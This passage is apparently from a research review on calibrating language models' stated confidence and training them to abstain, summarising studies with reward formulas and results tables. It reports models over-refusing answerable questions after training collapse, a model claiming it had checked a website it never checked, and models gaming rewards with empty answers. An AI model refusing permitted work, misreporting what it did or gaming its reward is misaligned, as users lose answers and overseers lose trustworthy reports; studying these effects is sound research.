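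In another experiment, the team trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Results on other tasks were mixed. On arithmetic the AUROC was 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.04 when the training had included arithmetic. On a story-completion task the AUROC was only 0.61, and calibration was very poor because the model gave nearly every question a low score.

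A model's predictions of its own success might reflect how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of how well the models predict their own success.

They also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, damaged calibration by making the models' probabilities far too extreme. Dividing the models' scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three tests, so the training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

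### Tests of newer models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. When the margin was one year, their average stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance, based on life tables, was just under 10%.

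People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence depends only loosely on difficulty, so it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. If so, models should be most overconfident about obscure facts, such as the expansions of rare acronyms.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

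Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. That comparison is harsh, because a model that got 60% right and always stated 60% would also do worse, at 0.24. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 any model can get by always stating 50%.

The two best models did far worse on the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam reports a variant of ECE calculated from each model's stated confidence. In the February 2026 figures, reproduced in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46%. Some of the exam's answer key may be wrong, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. One outside review suggested that about 30%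 of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Even so, the contrast fits the pattern that Michael and colleagues found.

A stronger model was also badly overconfident about research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 that proved suitable, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine (10%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.35, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09.

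Its ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The method probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since a model that picks the problems it rates highly will pick many that it overrates. Predicting the outcome of weeks of research also differs from judging an answer already given.

### A reward for honest confidence

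Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, because a lucky guess gets the full reward whatever confidence the model states. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that such training raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

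R = c − (q − c)²

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so the average is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

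The table applies this to an acronym that the model has a 20% chance of expanding correctly.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 |

If the model's second choice had a 5% chance of being right, giving that answer would earn at most 0.0025 on average, so the model should give its first choice.

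A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. Under that penalty, the expansion with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average even with honest confidence, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task of predicting random draws, where a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time, but not when they used the same penalty on ordinary questions. Rewarding calibration alone was worse, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

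### Results inside and outside the training domain

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was in the answer. The table also includes a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers. The last two columns are averages over six other tests.

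| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the team asked the model that was rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

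*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding accuracy and calibration together forces a trade-off between them. Damani and colleagues' results do not rule out a small trade-off. All three models they trained on HotpotQA were less accurate on that task with the Brier penalty, but each difference was less than one percentage point and within the margin of error.

Results differed widely among the other tests, which the averages don't show. SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, is the closest of the six to questions about rare acronyms. There the model trained with the Brier penalty got 12% right, with an ECE of 0.34 and a Brier score of 0.24. Its ECE was much better than the 0.88 of the model trained only on right answers, but a model that always stated 12% confidence would have had a better Brier score, about 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, an easy test, the model trained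 with the penalty got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. It must have been underconfident there, because a model that is right 91% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9 points on average. So its confidence still changed too little between easy and hard questions. A version trained on maths problems instead had an even worse ECE on SimpleQA, 0.54.

A developer could correct the model's average confidence by testing it on some acronyms with known expansions and scaling down its percentages. Its confidence would still be a poor guide to which expansions were right, because the trained model's AUROC on SimpleQA was only 0.60 and scaling does little to change which answers get higher confidence than others. None of these experiments tested acronyms separately, but the SimpleQA results suggest that calibration learned on general questions carries over only partly to narrow technical ones.

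One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained only on right answers named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The one trained with the Brier penalty named "Dr. David W. Schiedek", which is also wrong, but its 25% confidence is an improvement. In its analysis, the model sensibly noted that Schiedek was not a well-known figure in the field, but it also stated that the society's website does not name the winner, which it had not checked.

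### Asking for confidence in the prompt

Most users and many developers can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that tells the model to state its confidence in each answer, gives the points for each outcome (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". When a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it had been right to abstain.

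They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known subjects. The table shows the share of given answers that were wrong. The last column is for a simpler method, which keeps the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | Questions answered with I-CALM | Wrong, plain question | Wrong, I-CALM | Wrong, highest stated confidence |
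|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 56% | 53% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68% | 52% | 57% |

All three models made fewer errors by answering fewer questions. With the prompt, GPT-5-mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Zong and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to measure how well a model chooses when to abstain, and report that I-CALM beat the simpler method by 28.7% on average. Most of that average comes from Llama, which gained 78%. Gemini gained 16%, and GPT-5-mini did 8% worse. Asking for a confidence still helped GPT-5-mini, because without that part of the prompt it answered only 25% of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones to skip.

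The models didn't use the points to calculate when to answer. With these payoffs, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 70%. But the models' answers were right only 64%, 68% and 48% of the time, so many must have been below that threshold. In a version without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the threshold above 99%. GPT-5-mini abstained on 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. When the researchers instead offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, answering was never worthwhile, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

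Adding the parts of the prompt one at a time improved models' decisions about when to abstain in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. All the tests used short questions with one verifiable answer. The prompt cannot supply missing knowledge, but it may still be worth using for rare facts, since it reduced errors more on the least popular third of PopQA's subjects than on the most popular third.

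### What a stated percentage reflects

A model could learn to state percentages that have no link to its internal uncertainty, and some small models come close to this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of this overconfidence to a small group of components that raise stated confidence regardless of correctness. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably.

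Other experiments show that a model's stated confidence reflects something in its internal state. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model works out its confidence while answering, stores it internally right after the answer and retrieves it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues found that the internal state just before an answer predicted both the stated confidence and the confidence calculated from token probabilities, and that each of these two measures contained information the other lacked. But the same state separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59.

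In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

This gap could arise simply because the models based their choice on the same confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models that do not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence behind an answer, especially in reasoning models, so the separation may not be clean. Still, the result suggests that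 a stated percentage partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. A model that gives the same false expansion of an acronym every time may well state high confidence in it.

Training can change this link. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that a model trained to state its confidence adjusted the number much more on some questions than on others, in line with changes in its internal states. The training therefore changed more than the output format, but this does not prove that the number is an accurate probability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models already contain a usable signal of accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence. Steering the stated number to match that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Steering can help only where the signal exists, and the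 signal is weaker for errors that a model makes consistently.

### When a model is 20% sure

If training made a model's stated confidence perfectly accurate, an expansion of PGGB given with 20% confidence would be a labelled guess rather than a fabrication, but such answers would still be wrong four times out of five. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. Damani and colleagues' reward teaches the model to keep guessing rather than abstain, because a guess with an accurate stated confidence of 20% earns 0.04 on average and an empty answer earns nothing.

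If a model is 20% confident in its guess at what an acronym stands for, someone about to search the web might welcome the guess as a lead, while a clinician reading the acronym in a patient's notes might be safer without it. Whether the model should answer therefore also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how useful a right one would be.

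## Training a model to say it does not know

Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong, such as when its guess about an acronym has only a 20% chance of being right. They can do this by giving the model examples to imitate or by rewarding it for abstaining.

### Labelling questions by what the model gets right

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built training examples from an ordinary set of questions with an answer key. They asked the model each question once and checked its answer against the key. Each example contained the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model was sure, and then "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not.

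If the model could not expand PGGB, its R-Tuning example would give the right expansion followed by "I am unsure". R-Tuning therefore trains a model on facts it does not know. Gekhman and colleagues found this harmful after many passes over the data, but in R-Tuning the model saw the data only once. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. The later papers below compare their methods with something close to this variant, so their results do not apply directly to the original method.

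The labels describe what one model knew at one point in its training. If another model knows what PGGB stands for, or the original model learns it later, the label "unsure" would teach that model to doubt something it knows.

The labels also depend on how researchers test the model. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning that samples 256 answers to each question and counts the fact as unknown only if all of them are wrong. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an expansion correctly would get at least one of 256 independent guesses right 92% of the time, and the fact would then count as known. Asking only once can cause the opposite error, because a fact the model knows is labelled unknown if it slips on that one answer.

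Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested R-Tuning on LLaMA and OpenLLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They scored how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On subjects covered in training, R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but by less than one point in five of them. On other subjects, it scored higher in four of six. The largest model gained 10 and 13 points on the two question sets covering those other subjects, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points on one of them.

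A second version, which needs no answer key, samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. It scored higher than the original in eight of 12 comparisons, but it would label a question as certain if the model gave the same fabricated answer every time.

### A reward for abstaining

With reinforcement learning, nobody has to label the questions in advance, because the reward depends on how the model answers during training. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, with r normally set to 0. A guess with a chance p of being right earns on average

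p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is more than r only when

p > (1 + r) / 2

With r at 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, the same rule as under an open rubric with a penalty of 1. The threshold rises to 75% when r is 0.5 and falls to 25% when r is −0.5. At −1, abstaining scores the same as an error, so any guess is worth making.

A developer can also calculate the abstention reward from the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold t that the user sets. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives that method's abstention reward as 2t − 1, which is the formula above solved for r.

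Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows results on CRAG when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| CRAG, no documents (%) | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
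| Before training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 | 24.3 | 75.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning, 256-sample version | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 14.5 | 21.9 | 63.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL, 0 for abstaining | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by 28 percentage points and its right answers by only 1.4. After training, 30% of the answers Llama still gave were wrong, compared with 53% before. Qwen's right answers fell by 5.7 points. When Llama was given retrieved documents, TruthRL raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%.

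Wei and colleagues also varied r in the version with documents. Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions at r = −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5, so abstention rose with r, as the formula predicts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* when they retrained TruthRL with the same three values of r on three models and three question sets, without documents. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. On one set, Qwen3-8B answered 50.1% of questions with r at −0.5 and 46.4% with r at 0.5, although the threshold should have moved from 25% to 75%. The arithmetic of a training step may explain why r can have so little effect.

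### One training step

TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and training compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

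Suppose a model answers the PGGB question eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The rewards add up to 1 − 5 + 0 = −4, so the average is −0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The right answer has an advantage of 1.5 / 0.71, or about 2.1. Each wrong answer gets −0.7 and each abstention gets 0.7. The table compares this group with some others.

| Eight samples | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
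|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | 2.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, with −1 for abstaining | 2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.7 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 abstentions | – | – | 0 |

In the first group, the six attempts to answer have an average advantage of −0.24, well below the 0.7 for abstaining. The step therefore makes the model more likely to abstain, as it should when only one attempt in six is right. It also makes the right expansion more likely. In the third group, the model is usually right, so the step makes it less likely to abstain.

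If all eight samples are abstentions, they all receive the same reward, r. Each reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question, whatever the value of r. A model that never abstains during training never receives r, so the reward cannot encourage it to abstain.

The abstention reward, r, also cancels out in the fourth group. That group has only two kinds of outcome, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their rewards, and an abstention gets 1.7 for any r above −1. The value of r matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If such groups are uncommon, changing r will have little effect.

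### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that training can push a model into abstaining on everything, including questions it can answer. Let v be the model's internal score for answering, so that it answers with probability σ(v). Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. It should pull the model back if the model starts to abstain too much. The combined push on v is

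σ(v) [1 − σ(v)] × [average reward for answering − β (v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original score. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.00002 when it answers 0.002% of the time. It multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the original model, so both fade together as the model stops answering.

The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. In one of their simulations, the model was right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and a wrong answer lost 4.5 points. On average, answering gained 0.45 points on an easy question and lost 3.4 on a hard one. With a separate v for each question, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and skip the rest. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question, as the simulated one did, so losses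 on hard questions also made the simulated model less likely to answer easy ones. Even with a strong signal of which questions were easy, it ended up answering none, while the best policy would have answered 47%. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, answering every question gained 0.1 points on average and the collapse did not occur.

A developer could easily miss that the model is learning not to answer, because its average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

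Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, restricting its first token to either answer or refuse. They monitored 500 separate questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the facts. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions in a control experiment, the median stayed at 1.000.

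A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then recovered, though its average probability of answering ended at only 0.65.

These experiments subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the division did not cause the collapse. Dividing causes a different problem. When a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 so that it would answer only when more than 82% sure.

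To prevent both problems, Che and colleagues make the model answer every training question and report a confidence. Software withholds answers below a threshold only after training. With q for the stated confidence and c for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the reward is

αc + 1 − (q − c)²

The confidence reward of Damani and colleagues is the same as this one with α = 1, apart from the constant. Che and colleagues argue that α should be larger. Slightly raising the chance of a right answer changes the average reward by the size of the increase times α − 1 + 2q. A model that reports 0% confidence therefore gains nothing by improving its answer when α = 1, and when α = 0 it gains by making its answers to hard questions worse.

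With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%. Its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the larger model reached 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. In both cases, a probe read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that the repair works with percentages a model writes out.

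Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because it used a penalty of 1 and because its training questions, especially with documents, were probably easy enough that answering earned points on average. The second reason is less convincing if Wei and colleagues also trained without documents, because both of their models initially gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG without them. Stronger models are less likely to collapse at a low penalty. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so answering them all would earn points overall at a penalty of 1 but lose points at a penalty of 9.

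### Rewards that follow the model's answers

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did see a collapse at a penalty of 1. They used TruthRL's rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. When each training step used only 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. It could word its refusals freely, so the problem is not limited to the forced first token in Che and colleagues' test. With larger batches, accuracy fell early on but training did not collapse. Gao and colleagues blame groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups are common early in training, and abstaining always earns the higher reward in them.

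KARL changes the reward for abstaining according to what the model gets right during training. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. An abstention earns −1 if at least one sample in the group is correct, and 1 if none is. Unlike the labels in R-Tuning, KARL's labels for what the model knows therefore stay up to date as it learns.

Training has two stages. In the first, the changing reward applies to half the questions. On the other half, the model is rewarded only for right answers, so that it keeps trying to answer. In the second, the changing reward applies to all questions. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 NQ questions and tested on other NQ questions.

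| Natural Questions (%) | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

Training with KARL made both models more accurate and cut their wrong answers by 39 and 20 percentage points. The models also kept many right answers that they lost when trained with TruthRL's rewards, particularly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But 48% of the answers Qwen gave after KARL were wrong, compared with 30% after training with TruthRL's rewards.

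The second stage also lost more right answers than Gao and colleagues suggest when they say it turns persistent errors into abstentions without erasing earlier gains. Without it, Llama got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong. Adding it reduced wrong answers by nearly 15 percentage points and right answers by 8. When the first stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and could not bring them back.

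KARL can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model guesses blindly among 20 plausible expansions of an acronym, at least one of eight samples will be right 34% of the time. In those cases, KARL penalizes the model for abstaining on an acronym it does not know.

TIAR makes a smaller change to TruthRL. It calculates advantages in the usual way and then adds

1 − 2 × (right answers / all attempts to answer)

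to each abstention's advantage. In the group with one right answer and five wrong ones, this is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, and raises the abstention's advantage from 0.7 to about 1.4. With five right answers and one wrong one, it lowers the advantage from −0.7 to −1.4. The adjustment leaves the other advantages alone. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward itself, it also weakened the signal from rare right answers and lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points.

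They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. Their main measure, abstention F1, is high when a model abstains on most unanswerable questions and on few others. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 parts of the benchmark, but average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% and 72.7%). The table shows one dataset from each category.

| Abstention F1 | TruthRL, Llama | TIAR, Llama | TruthRL, Qwen3 | TIAR, Qwen3 |
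|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 95.8 | 97.9 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 84.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Outdated answer | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Missing context | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| False premise | 58.0 | 58.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Subjective | 74.8 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

These differences are too small and mixed to show a real improvement. TIAR's 2.1-point lead for Llama in the first row comes from a single mistaken abstention, because the dataset seems to have only 23 unanswerable questions. Pan and colleagues ran each kind of training once, and the model that graded the answers agreed with human graders 82% of the time. Their claim of the best F1 in five of six categories is generous because it pools the two models and counts ties. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it does not show how much either method improved abstention.

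### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to abstain on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and to explain what is missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on the maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30% of which are unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points and a correct explanation of what is missing adds 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1 point.

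The table shows results on their own test of about 2,900 questions, which cover many subjects besides maths.

| Abstain-Test (%) | Right, answerable | "I don't know", answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained with correct explanation, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
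| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and usually gave the right reason. It was also more accurate on answerable questions than the model it started from. But a version trained only on answerable questions scored another 10 points higher on them and almost never declined one, so learning to abstain left the model substantially less accurate on answerable questions than it could have been.

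Explaining what is missing would be useful with an ambiguous acronym such as PGGB, since a model could ask which field it comes from. The reward is less suitable when the user names the field and the model doesn't know the expansion. That question is answerable, so "I don't know" earns −1 while a fabricated expansion earns 0. A model trained this way on acronyms would get a higher reward by guessing. Liang and colleagues had a practical reason for penalizing "I don't know" on answerable questions, because without the penalty the model wrongly declined 36.2% of them.

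### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether abstention training does anything that a separate filter could not. A filter lets the model answer every question, estimates its confidence and withholds answers below a threshold. Comparing the two is difficult because a method can reduce errors simply by answering less. The researchers therefore set the filter to answer the same share of questions as the trained model, then compared how many of the remaining answers were wrong:

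share wrong = (errors before − errors corrected − errors withheld) / answers given

"Errors corrected" is the number of wrong answers that training made right, minus the number of right answers it made wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and is then trained to withhold 40 answers. If 34 of those 40 would have been wrong and training corrects three errors among the rest, 13 of the 60 remaining answers are wrong, or 22%. A filter that withholds answers equally well but corrects none would leave 16 wrong, or 27%.

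TruthRL's advantage over a filter based on semantic entropy came from making the model better at answering, by a net 5.1% of the answers it gave. The two methods were about equally good at choosing when to abstain. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% of the filter's.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore combined ordinary accuracy training with a filter in a method they call TAPS. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using three sets of trivia questions without giving the models any documents. The table shows the average share of the answers the models gave that were wrong. Each row compares methods that answered the same number of questions.

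| Method compared | Its answers wrong (%) | Filter alone, probe (%) | TAPS, semantic entropy (%) | TAPS, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, r = 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, r = −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 25.9 |

Even a filter on the untrained model did better than R-Tuning. TAPS with a probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, where TAPS was 5 points better. On the other two models the methods were about equally accurate, with TAPS 0.3 points worse.

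The stronger argument for TAPS is that it lets whoever deploys a model control how often it answers. A hospital could set a high threshold and a search engine a low one, using the same model. A model trained with TruthRL has a single answering rate, and adding a filter can only lower it, because the model produces no answer to release when it abstains. Like TAPS, Che and colleagues' repair keeps abstention out of training.

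A developer using TAPS has to fit the filter after the accuracy training, because that training often weakened the model's own signals of confidence, especially in Llama. A newly fitted probe still worked well, but fitting one requires many answers already marked right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues found that probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of question, so a probe fitted on trivia might also fail on acronyms.

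### Limits of knowledge or the look of a question

A model can learn to abstain in two ways. It may respond to an internal sign that it lacks the fact, or to a question's resemblance to those it was trained to abstain on. Both methods would do well on test questions similar to the training set. They should perform differently on new kinds of question, where a model that relies on resemblance would abstain when it has the fact or answer when it doesn't.

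Models trained on "I don't know" labels do badly on this test. Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG with their version of R-Tuning, then gave it school maths problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, although it had solved 83.0% before training. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model in a similar way, and it abstained on 87.8% of multiple-choice science questions, on which it had scored 81.7% before training.

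These failures cast doubt on the most relevant result for invented names. Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked their R-Tuning models questions about made-up concepts, and the models declined 96% to 99% of them. Ordinary fine-tuned models declined at most 21%. But every question in that test should have been declined, so a model that declined nearly everything would have scored just as well. The original R-Tuning may be less prone to declining too often than the later versions, since it does not replace answers with "I don't know", but this can't be determined from the test.

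Reinforcement learning transfers better. TruthRL, trained on CRAG, abstained on only 2.7% of the maths problems and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before. KARL, trained on NQ, cut Llama's wrong answers on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5%, while right answers rose by 1.9 points. If the model had learned only to avoid medical-sounding questions, it would have lost many right answers.

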